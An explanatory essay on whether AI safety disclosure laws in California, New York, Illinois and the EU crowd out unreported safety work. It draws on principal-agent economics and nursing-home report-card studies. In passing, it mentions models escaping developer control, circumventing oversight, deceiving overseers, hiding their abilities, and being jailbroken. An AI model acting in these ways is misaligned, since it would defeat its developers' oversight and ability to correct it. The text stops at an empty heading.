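# Whether mandatory AI disclosure reduces investment in other safety measures

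## What AI disclosure laws require and what crowding out would mean

Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules for general-purpose models. The three state laws are largely disclosure mandates, which require a firm to give the public or an authority information about its products but not to reach any set level of safety.

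A developer under the Californian law has to keep a public safety framework current, write up its risk assessments for each new model and send summaries to a state office, by default every three months. The people who know enough to write these documents are probably the same people who test the models, secure them and study how they go wrong. If writing reports leaves them less time for testing, security or alignment research (which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend), and less of that work gets done, economists would call the loss crowding out. Disclosure could also have the opposite effect, since a developer that must describe its security in public may find reasons to improve it.

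### The duties compared

The three state laws follow one template, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's came first, and its text is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The California law applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

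The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats these definitions almost word for word. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two thresholds, according to a Mondaq legal summary of the final version. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations (DLA Piper, 2025).

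| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500m revenue | As California | As California | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties where there is systemic risk |
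| Published | Safety framework; report with each new model | As California | As California, plus redacted audit report | Summary of training content |
| Filed but not published | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | As California, plus ownership details | As California, plus ownership details | Technical documentation on request; incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours | "Without undue delay" |
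| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m | 3% of world turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Text or summary | AGORA | Mondaq | Illinois General Assembly | Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 |

The state laws centre on a safety framework, in which a large developer describes its approach to ten matters. These include the capability thresholds at which it treats a model as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of model weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to run the model), and the risks of using its own models internally. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may include all this in the system card, the technical document that many companies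 already issue with a model. It may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

A risk counts as "catastrophic" here only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

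Much of the remaining information never reaches the public. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from its public records law, and Illinois does the same under its Freedom of Information Act. The public gets only an anonymised, aggregated report on incidents each year, starting in January 2027 in California, in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. If a disclosure law works by letting customers or investors compare firms, these filings can do little to help.

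Illinois, unlike the other two states, also requires an annual audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party with expertise in frontier-model safety, may not tie the fee to the result, and must give the auditor the unredacted documents. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act on frameworks and reports, describes any material deviations, and assesses internal controls. The audit tests whether a company did what its framework says, but not whether the framework was ambitious enough.

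### Their standing in December 2026

California's law is the only one of the three state laws already in force. New York's governor signed the final RAISE amendment in March 2026. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's registration portal is open and that large developers operating in the state must register by January 1, 2027. On November 17, the attorney general announced a unit that will lead the state's enforcement of the Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Illinois's governor signed that state's Act on July 6, 2026, according to National Law Review. Its duty to report incidents has no later start date, so it begins when the Act takes effect in January.

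In Europe, the AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models from August 2025 and lets the European Commission fine them from August 2026. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, as one way to show that they comply.

No federal statute displaces the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the attempts so far: an executive order of December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, a White House legislative framework in March 2026, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced on July 23, would go further. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident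 reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed to let stricter state laws stand. The other, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). As of December 2, states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Federal legislation would matter for SB 53 in particular, because the statute gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it.

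### Duties to inform and duties to act

Most of the state duties only require developers to disclose information. A developer that publishes an accurate report on a poorly protected model has met the duty to report. Developers can also submit incident notices, quarterly summaries, and New York's and Illinois's ownership filings without improving a model's protections, although Illinois forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing. The ban on materially false or misleading statements covers what developers disclose, not the conduct they describe.

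One clause of SB 53 goes beyond disclosure by requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its own commitments. But the developer decides what those commitments are, and it can change them if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents this as the design of the law, in which companies devise the practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the expertise, while public bodies check the claims.

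The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California's law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law largely supports this. It protects employees who report dangers and requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but it does not require anyone to audit developers. The penalties are also modest, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. In both California and Illinois, penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents.

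New York's legislature passed a firmer rule in June 2025. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model it had judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Mondaq's summary of the final law lists no such ban.

The European rules impose more duties beyond disclosure. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. The Act leaves the meaning of words such as "adequate" to codes, standards and enforcement, but a provider that fully disclosed its poor security would still be in breach. Any effect of the Act on safety spending would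 therefore combine the effects of reporting and of these direct duties.

California may move the same way. In September 2026 the state created a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a register of AI auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). In November its governor released recommendations that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing and have the power to order a model's emergency shutdown (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). If the legislature adopted these recommendations, California would have minimum safety standards on top of its disclosure mandate.

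### The work that might lose out

AI developers do several kinds of safety work, and the required documents show some kinds far better than others. Each kind includes both reported safety (what the required information shows) and unreported safety (what it doesn't).

Model evaluation, the testing of what a model can do and how it behaves, is the most visible safety measure. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. Smaller harms, such as bad medical advice or help with petty fraud, fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, so this requirement doesn't cover tests for them. A summary also gives only a rough idea of how hard the testers tried.

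Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and restricting who may use it. A developer has to describe in its framework how it applies these safeguards, but it does not have to include measured failure rates for them in the model report.

The framework also covers the security of model weights, though the developer may redact the details. In California and Illinois, unauthorised access to the weights counts as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model, the company would not have to notify the state under that heading unless the theft led to such harm.

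Alignment research is even harder to observe through published documents. None of the ten framework topics explicitly mentions it. The closest is managing risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight mechanisms. A developer could halve its long-term alignment research without changing the documents it publishes.

Finally, outsiders see monitoring after release mainly through the incidents it finds. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors less will have fewer incidents to report.

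Crowding out, if it happens at all, is therefore most likely in alignment research and much of the monitoring, where outsiders would also have the most trouble noticing it.

### Less than there would have been

Crowding out means that effort on other safety measures is lower than it would have been without the mandate. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the mandate, and last year's figures are a poor substitute. Suppose a developer had 50 alignment researchers before a law and 80 two years later. If it would have had 100 without the law, the law crowded out 20 of them even though the team grew. If it would have had only 70, the law caused a spillover, which is the opposite of crowding out and means that a mandate raises effort on safety measures it doesn't cover.

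Developers would do a good deal of paperwork even without the law. California's legislature found, in the opening section of SB 53, that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them did so consistently or sufficiently. For a company with an established framework and system cards, the law adds only the quarterly summaries, legal review, and perhaps more cautious drafting. It adds much more work for a company that had published little, so the same law could crowd out safety work at one firm and have no measurable effect at another.

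The claim that disclosure "reduces safety investment" could mean any of three things, none of which implies another: total spending on safety falls, spending on unreported safety work falls, or the models become less safe.

Suppose a developer would have spent $100 million on safety without a disclosure law, with $40 million going to work it would have to report under the law and $60 million to other work. Under the law, it spends $55 million on the reported work, including the cost of writing the reports, and $50 million on the rest. The $10 million fall in unreported spending is crowding out, but anyone who looked only at total spending would miss it because the total rises by $5 million.

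Whether the models are now less safe depends on what the money bought. If most of the extra $15 million went on drafting and legal review, and the lost $10 million would have paid for research into models that deceive their overseers, safety has probably fallen. If the $15 million paid for tests that exposed a dangerous capability before release, safety may well have risen despite the crowding out. Total spending can also fall harmlessly, for instance when a shared reporting format means companies no longer have to answer the same questions for several customers.

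Money is only one measure of effort. A developer could weaken its security team by moving its three best security engineers to compliance work, without changing any line of its budget.

### Estimating an effect that nobody can observe

Since the world without the law is out of sight, researchers look for a substitute. The commonest method in the study of reporting rules is difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a group that comes under a new rule with the change in a similar group that doesn't. With invented figures for the average number of security staff per firm:

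| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms under the rule | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Similar firms not under it | 50 | 75 | +25 |

Firms under the rule added ten security staff each, while the other firms added 25. If the covered firms would also have added 25 without the rule, its estimated effect is 10 − 25 = −15, or 15 fewer security staff per covered firm. If the other firms had added only 4, the estimate would have been a positive spillover of 6.

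The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the rule, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Economists call this parallel trends. The groups can start at different levels. Researchers usually check whether they moved together in the years before the rule. If they did, the assumption is more believable but not proven, since something else may have affected only one group when the rule took effect. The estimate also goes wrong if covered firms act early, between a law's passage and its start, or if uncovered firms copy them.

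The method is hard to apply to frontier AI. Few companies train models above 10^26 operations, and moving the head office doesn't exempt a company from the laws. New York's, for example, applies to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. The companies available for comparison are mostly smaller, with different products and growth rates. A researcher would also need figures on unreported safety work from both groups, which the laws don't require anyone to produce.

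## When reporting one kind of safety lowers effort on another

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents economists' standard model of what happens when an employer can measure, and so reward, only some of what an employee does. Its running example is a proposal to pay schoolteachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder, while critics thought teachers would drill the tested basics and neglect creative thinking and good writing, which the tests miss. In the model, the effect of such pay depends largely on whether teaching the basics makes it harder or easier to teach the rest.

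A disclosure mandate puts an AI developer in a similar position. The safety work the developer must report corresponds to the tested basics, and any other safety work it could do corresponds to what isn't tested.

### A developer with two kinds of safety work

Suppose a developer chooses an amount of reported effort, e₁, and an amount of unreported effort, e₂. Each unit of reported effort brings it a gain of b₁, perhaps from customers who read model reports or from penalties it avoids. Each unit of unreported effort brings it b₂, perhaps because accidents are expensive or because its staff care about the work. The developer picks the two amounts that maximise

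b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ − ½e₁² − ½e₂² − k·e₁e₂

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort cost more than the last, as happens when a company has already hired the best candidates. The final term links the two kinds of work. If k is positive, more of one makes the other more expensive (they are substitutes), and if k is negative, more of one makes the other cheaper (they are complements). The value of k must lie between −1 and 1, because at 1 or above the developer would generally put everything into one kind of work, and at −1 or below it would expand both without limit.

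The developer adds reported effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in, and does the same with unreported effort:

b₁ = e₁ + k·e₂
b₂ = e₂ + k·e₁

The first equation gives e₁ = b₁ − k·e₂. Putting that into the second and solving for e₂ gives

e₂ = (b₂ − k·b₁) / (1 − k²)

and, by symmetry, e₁ = (b₁ − k·b₂) / (1 − k²).

A mandate that makes reported safety more rewarding raises b₁. Because 1 − k² is positive, unreported effort then falls only if k is positive. In the table, b₂ stays at 1 and b₁ rises from 1 to 1.5.

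| | Reported effort | Unreported effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (k = 0.5) | 0.67 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.33 | 1.33 → 1.67 |
| No link (k = 0) | 1 → 1.5 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2.5 |
| Complements (k = −0.5) | 2 → 2.67 | 2 → 2.33 | 4 → 5 |

Total effort rises in every row, even the one where the mandate halves unreported effort. In the substitutes case, a stronger reward would reduce unreported effort further, and the developer would stop it altogether once b₁ reached 2.

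In the model, even a company with a sincere commitment to safety cuts its unreported work when b₁ rises. Such a company has a higher b₂ and does more unreported work at every level of b₁, but when b₁ rises by 0.5, e₂ falls by 0.5k/(1 − k²), whatever the value of b₂. American nursing homes provide some evidence for this. Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* found that after the government began publishing selected quality scores, nonprofit homes were as responsive as for-profit ones. Their quality improved on the disclosed dimensions and declined on the less disclosed ones.

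### When the trade is still worth making

Each unit of reported effort the developer adds displaces k units of unreported effort. At k = 0.5, the developer adds 0.67 units of reported effort and drops 0.33 units of unreported effort, so safety still improves unless a unit of unreported effort is worth more than twice as much as a unit of reported effort. In general, this break-even ratio is 1/k, which is 5 at k = 0.2 but only about 1.1 at k = 0.9.

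Nobody knows how much long-term alignment research is worth compared with another round of tests for a model report. The research might be worth many times as much, or it might produce nothing.

The calculation also assumes that all reported effort is real safety work, but some of it may be gaming, which improves the reported figure without making models safer. If only 40% of the added effort makes models safer, the gain shrinks to 0.27 units, less than the 0.33 units lost, so safety falls even if the two kinds of work are equally valuable.

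Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus on a measured task contains the same threshold. With the costs used here, the bonus is proportional to B₁ − k·B₂, where B₁ is the measured task's value to the employer and B₂ is the unmeasured task's. At k = 0.5, the best bonus falls to zero when the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one. Beyond that point, the employer would do better to penalise measured output.

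They also consider a more extreme case, in which all tasks compete for the worker's attention and the unmeasured work is essential. In that case, the employer should pay no bonus at all. They suggest this is why home remodelling contracts so rarely reward builders for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. A builder chasing the bonus would skimp on careful work and helpful advice, which the owner cannot measure.

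An employer can adjust the bonus, but a legislature that mandates disclosure leaves it to customers, investors and prosecutors to decide how strongly to reward or penalize companies for what they disclose. So b₁ could be well above or below the best level for safety.

### Where the link between the two comes from

Experiments show that k can be positive for individual workers. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues ran a field experiment on piece-rate bonuses with 126 workers in Chinese factories. The workers produced more, but quality fell. A company is less constrained than a factory worker because it can hire more people, while a worker has a fixed number of hours in a shift. But if the right specialists are hard to find, the company faces a similar limit.

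At an AI developer, model evaluations and alignment research compete for many of the same researchers and computer chips, which raises k. They can also share tools, which lowers k. For example, software that tests whether a model hides its abilities could serve both a published assessment and unpublished research on deception.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that under the earlier policy, Anthropic concentrated on a few security measures, especially ones that protect model weights. He worries that the company therefore underinvested in the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against all sorts of attack. But he also credits the policy with expanding Anthropic's security capacity. It pushed many departments to work together on resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get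 around a model's safeguards), and some of what they learned should be useful against other kinds of misuse.

These are one insider's impressions. The policy also called for specific protections as well as documents, so a rule that required only documentation might have weaker effects in both directions.

In the model, the developer's choices depend only on its own costs and gains. Even if evaluations and alignment research protect the public far better together than apart, a developer that gains nothing from combining them has no reason to keep up alignment research when the reward for evaluations rises. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same point about employers, whose best choice of bonus depends on how tasks are linked in the worker's costs but not on how they are linked in the employer's benefits. The model contains only one company, so it leaves out supply chains in which one firm's duty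 changes another firm's effort.

### What customers do with the information

Customers can make the two kinds of effort reinforce each other. Suppose they read a good report as a sign that the developer is careful in general, and give it more business. The developer then has more to lose if a failure in its unreported work comes to light, which makes that work more valuable to it. In the model, this adds a term s·e₁e₂ to the developer's gains, and k − s replaces k. If k is 0.5 and s is 0.3, the link shrinks to 0.2. If s is 1, the link becomes −0.5 and the mandate raises unreported effort.

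The argument depends on failures becoming known. If they stay hidden, customers who take a good report as proof of general care only raise b₁, which worsens crowding out.

Customers also have to notice the reports, and often they don't. *Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the research on published quality ratings. In one study, ratings of health plans led only 0.7% of federal pensioners to choose a different plan. In another, General Motors employees responded to overall ratings but not to specific measures. If AI customers are equally indifferent, and regulators do little with the reports, b₁ will hardly change, and the mandate will have little effect through rewards in either direction.

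Even when k is zero, greater customer attention to one attribute can create a different problem by reducing a firm's investment in another. *Information gathering externalities for a multi-attribute good* (Bar-Isaac, Caruana and Cuñat, 2011) models a monopolist whose product has two attributes. Checking an attribute takes time and effort, and each buyer checks at most one before deciding whether to buy. When the first attribute becomes easier to check, some buyers check it instead of the second. The firm then loses fewer sales if the second attribute is poor, so it invests less in it.

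Business school rankings, for example, made starting salaries and facilities easy to compare. As a result, fewer applicants asked alumni about long-term careers, and schools tailored their programmes to the rankings.

The effect can be sizeable. This example uses the illustrative cost function and evenly spread tastes from Bar-Isaac and colleagues, with a price of 0.6 and a cost of 0.05 for checking the second attribute. If the cost of checking the first attribute falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the share of buyers who check the second drops from 56% to 48%, and the chance that the second is of high quality drops from 68% to 58%. Buyers as a group can end up worse off, because no buyer considers that their own checking keeps up quality for everyone else.

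In the developer's model, the mandate has lowered b₂. A bank that used to send an AI developer its own security questions might accept the published framework instead and stop asking about anything the framework leaves out.

### The cost of the paperwork itself

Writing reports also takes time and money, whether or not anyone rewards the results. Suppose compliance costs the developer the same amount however much safety work it does. Its profit falls by that amount, but one more unit of either kind of effort still costs and earns what it did before. Both equations for the developer's choice therefore stay the same, and so do e₁ and e₂. A developer that found it worth employing 50 alignment researchers before the law would still find it worth employing them afterward.

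A fixed cost can still drive a company out of a market. Dranove and Jin cite a study of small US companies traded over the counter, in which new disclosure rules raised costs and forced smaller firms out. Such exits are less likely under the American AI laws because their main duties fall only on large developers.

Much of the paperwork is not new for those companies. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that they "are basically already doing these things". Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's policy now commits it to a risk report every three to six months. The report's contents appear to broadly match what California expects in its quarterly summaries, so one analysis might serve for both.

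Some compliance costs are variable. If a lawyer has to review each test before it is reported, testing becomes more expensive, which works like a cut in b₁. Incident reporting raises the cost of monitoring in the same way. Economic models of data breaches contain a similar tension between detecting problems and preventing them.

Reporting with a fixed cost reduces other safety work only if the developer can't increase its spending to cover the paperwork. That could happen because the safety budget is capped, few experts can write the reports, or managers have limited attention.

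Suppose a safety team has 100 people, and 40 do work that appears in the required reports while 60 do other safety work. Reporting then takes up ten people's time.

| | Writing reports | Reported safety work | Other safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| No hiring, loss shared in proportion | 10 | 36 | 54 |
| No hiring, reported work protected | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Ten hires, as good as those they replace | 10 | 40 | 60 |
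| Ten hires, half as productive in the first year | 10 | 40 | 55 |

Without hiring, the team loses a tenth of its safety work. If managers protect the work that will appear in the reports, the whole loss falls on the other 60 people, whose output drops by a sixth. If the company hires ten equally good people, it loses no safety work but pays ten more salaries. The last row, in which managers also protect reported work, is probably closer to what happens when reports need people who know the models well. The company moves experienced staff to reporting and replaces them with newcomers. Hiring professional writers instead would help, but they would still have to interview the researchers. If the interviews took each of the 100 people an hour out of a 40-hour week, the team would lose the equivalent of 2.5 people.

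Karnofsky gives some reason to worry that reporting on one kind of safety could lower effort on another. Safety-minded staff often do much of the work that a policy like Anthropic's creates, and they "risk being diverted" from what should be their top priorities. A company could guard against this by setting a minimum staffing level. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals. Legislators could also require such a minimum, but the law would then be more than a disclosure mandate.

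A company can add staff time more easily than managers' attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat attention as a single resource divided among tasks, so giving more to one task raises the cost of effort on every other. If executives spend their weeks approving filings, decisions about both kinds of safety work will wait. Suppose the delay adds 0.1 to the cost of each unit of effort. With k at 0.5 and both gains at 1, each kind of effort drops from 0.67 to 0.60, even though the paperwork looked like a fixed cost.

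One remedy is to divide the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the hardest to another. The first worker can then have strong incentives without neglecting the tasks that are hard to measure. They admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks. Risk reports, for example, are hard to separate from research because a compliance team needs what the researchers know to write them.

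Anthropic has a separate document for its legal duties, the Frontier Compliance Framework, according to Williams and Freund. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company wants to keep that policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". Separating the documents may keep legal duties from setting the company's safety priorities, but the same people could still be writing both.

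### Telling the mechanisms apart

The mechanisms predict different patterns in the hours and money a developer spends on each kind of work, excluding report writing.

| Mechanism | Reported work | Unreported work | Further signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution (k above zero) | Rises | Falls | Strongest where both need the same staff or chips |
| Buyers stop checking | Rises or stays level | Falls | Customers ask fewer questions of their own |
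| Reinforcement (k below zero) | Rises | Rises | Strongest where failures come to light |
| Paperwork under a capped budget or headcount | Falls or stays level | Falls | Fades once the company can hire |
| Managers' attention | Falls | Falls | Worst near filing deadlines, even with new hires |
| Paperwork with free hiring | No change | No change | Compliance staff grows |

A fall in unreported work is weak evidence for any one mechanism, because four of the six would cause it. Changes in reported work are more informative. If reported work rises while unreported work falls, the developer is responding to rewards. If both fall, it is more likely that paperwork is using up staff or attention.

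It also matters who reads the report. Paperwork takes time even if nobody reads it, but substitution requires someone to reward the reported results. Customers never see California's quarterly summaries, for example. If a developer's unreported safety work fell after it began filing them, paperwork would be the first explanation to consider, unless state officials were pressuring the developer over what they read.

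Researchers have tested several of these predictions together in nursing homes. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after public report cards began, reported scores improved, unreported scores deteriorated, and demand became sensitive to the reported scores. The study found no sign that homes had cut staff or other inputs to quality. These results are much more consistent with homes shifting effort between tasks than with tighter budgets.

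*Impact of public reporting on unreported quality of care* (Werner, Konetzka and Kruse, 2009) studied short-stay patients recovering after hospital treatment and found that unreported care improved in high-ranking homes and worsened in low-ranking ones. This may mean that k differs between firms. Good homes may have had systems that improved all their care at once, while weak ones may have been able to raise their published scores only by taking staff time from something else. The average effect across all firms could then be close to zero even though the weakest were cutting back on unreported care.

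## Report cards for nursing homes and heart surgeons

American nursing homes provide one of the most direct tests of whether disclosure crowds out other efforts. In 2002 the federal government began publishing a small set of quality measures for each home, while inspectors continued to check many aspects of care that the measures left out. Researchers could therefore compare changes in reported and unreported care.

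Most nursing homes are private but depend on public money. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, note that the government owns only 6% of nursing homes, while Medicare and Medicaid (the public insurance programmes for older and for poorer Americans) are the main payers for three-quarters of residents.

In 1998 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs both programmes, launched a website for comparing nursing homes. At first the site focused on inspection results and average staffing, according to *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite*. The Nursing Home Quality Initiative added measures of residents' health in 2002, and in 2008 CMS began summarising each home's record with a rating of one to five stars.

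### Care that CMS published and care that it left out

Most of the new measures were rates of decline or harm, so a lower figure was better. In the paper on nonprofit homes, Lu tracks five: the shares of residents who needed more help with daily activities, spent most of their time in bed or a chair, had become less able to move around their room, had lost control of their bladder or bowels, or had become more depressed or anxious. Other measures covered pain, bedsores and physical restraints.

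Two sets of records cover much of the remaining care. The first comes from inspectors, who visit each home about once a year and check roughly 190 aspects of its work. They issue a deficiency citation for any aspect that falls below the minimum standard. CMS groups these aspects into quality of care, quality of life and administration, and the published measures belong mostly to quality of care. Quality of life includes dignity, activities and clean linen, while administration includes staff training and the confidentiality of records. The second set is the health assessments that homes must complete for their residents, which contain far more than CMS publishes.

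Families could look up the citations, but the lists were long and hard to compare between homes. "Unreported" care in these studies therefore means care that is harder to find out about.

In CMS's evaluation of the pilot phase, which Lu quotes, 88% of nursing homes in the pilot states had heard of the initiative, and 77% said it was part of why they decided to work on quality. Phone calls asking for information about nursing homes more than doubled, and visits to the quality pages of Medicare's website rose tenfold.

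### Pilot states against the rest

CMS started the initiative in Colorado, Florida, Maryland, Ohio, Rhode Island and Washington in April 2002 and extended it to the whole country in November. For about seven months, it applied only to homes in those six states. Lu used this staggered start in the 2012 study whose findings on reported scores, unreported scores and demand support the multitask model. The paper on nonprofits also uses it and gives effect sizes.

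That paper covers 5,434 homes inspected between January and September 2002, and leaves out states that already had their own report cards. In the pilot states, some homes had their yearly inspection before April and others after. Lu compares the difference between these two groups with the same difference in the other states, using a difference-in-differences design. Before April, total citations moved in parallel in the pilot states and the other states.

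The estimates below are for for-profit homes. The effects in nonprofit homes did not differ significantly.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of reporting | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| **Reported measures (share of residents)** | | |
| Mostly in bed or a chair | −0.97 percentage points | 10% level |
| Without bladder or bowel control | −1.04 percentage points | 5% level |
| Needing more help with daily activities | −0.14 percentage points | Not significant |
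| Less able to move around | −0.89 percentage points | Not significant |
| More depressed or anxious | −2.29 percentage points | Not significant |
| **Citations per inspection** | | |
| Unreported quality of care | −0.01 | Not significant |
| Unreported quality of life and administration | +1.03 | 1% level |
| All citations, reported and unreported | +1.24 | 1% level |

An average inspection produced 4.5 unreported citations for quality of life and administration, so the estimated increase is about 23%. Unreported quality of care hardly changed. Lu suggests that two effects cancelled out. Some unreported clinical care uses the same routines as the reported measures and improves with them, while other care competes with them for nurses' time. For example, a nurse who gets residents out of bed more often may also prevent a fall, but has less time to organise an outing. In the multitask model's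 terms, the link between reported and unreported work seems to have been close to zero for clinical care and positive for the rest.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In for-profit homes, the average number of citations for quality of life and administration rose from 4.64 to 4.88 in the pilot states and fell from 4.69 to 4.62 elsewhere. The simple difference-in-differences is 0.31, less than a third of the 1.03 that Lu estimates after adjusting for the type of home, the season and the state. Some of those adjustments are so detailed that they may absorb most of the variation the estimate relies on. When Lu replaced them with a separate trend for each state, the estimate was 1.15. But with only six pilot states, an unrelated change in one or two of them could change the estimate substantially.

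Citations are also an imperfect measure of care. Inspectors issue them only when a home falls below a minimum standard, so a home that slipped from excellent to adequate would not receive one. And inspectors in the pilot states may have become stricter once the initiative drew attention to nursing homes.

If homes did neglect unreported work, they probably did so within a roughly constant budget rather than by spending less. Lu estimates that nonprofit homes in the pilot states spent about 1% less per unit of service, and about 1% more on labour, than they otherwise would have. Neither figure differs significantly from zero, although the margins of error are 7 or 8 percentage points in each direction.

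Lu's estimates for nonprofit homes conflict. The main analysis implies that the initiative led to about 0.8 more citations per inspection at these homes. Lu also tested whether donations mattered, on the theory that small donors cannot monitor a home and so rely on its published scores. For every additional percentage point of revenue that came from donations, a home received 0.39 more citations per inspection after reporting began. But the same estimates imply that the initiative led to about 0.8 fewer citations at a nonprofit home with the average donation share, 2.2% of revenue. Nonprofit homes that depended on donors may well have shifted effort towards the published scores, but it is unclear whether nonprofit homes in general did.

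### Patients recovering after a hospital stay

Werner, Konetzka and Kruse reached a more favourable result in their study of short-stay care at 13,683 facilities. Clinical measures that CMS did not publish improved on average after reporting began, although they improved only in high-ranking homes and not in low-ranking ones.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. Werner and colleagues used clinical measures, which most resemble the unreported quality-of-care citations, where Lu found no change. Lu found deterioration in quality of life and administration, which clinical measures largely miss. Neither study finds that unreported clinical care got worse on average.

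The patients differed too, since Medicare pays for most short-stay patients' care, while long-stay residents rely largely on Medicaid. A steady flow of new short-stay patients gives a home more chances to win business with a better reputation, which may have encouraged broader improvement. Inspectors' citations cover the whole home, including residents who have lived there for years and are unlikely to move.

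Lu's design is the better test of crowding out on average, because homes outside the pilot states show roughly what would have happened during the same months without the initiative. Werner and colleagues compare care before and after a national change, so any general improvement in post-hospital care during those years could look like a spillover. But Lu's comparison covers less than half a year after the launch, which leaves little time for homes to hire or retrain staff. Crowding out could fade as they adjust, or grow as they learn which efforts raise their scores.

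Werner and colleagues provide the better evidence on which homes are most at risk, namely those that start with low scores. The AI equivalent would be a company with a small safety team that had published little before the law took effect.

Chen and Dillender examined 14 kinds of nursing home inspection citation for which they could measure the quality of the care concerned. Some citations led homes to make lasting improvements in that care within a quarter or two. Citations with vaguer criteria and lower fines had little effect. They found only limited evidence that a citation improved or worsened care in areas that the inspectors had not cited. Pressure on one aspect of care does not always draw effort away from others.

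### Better scores without better care

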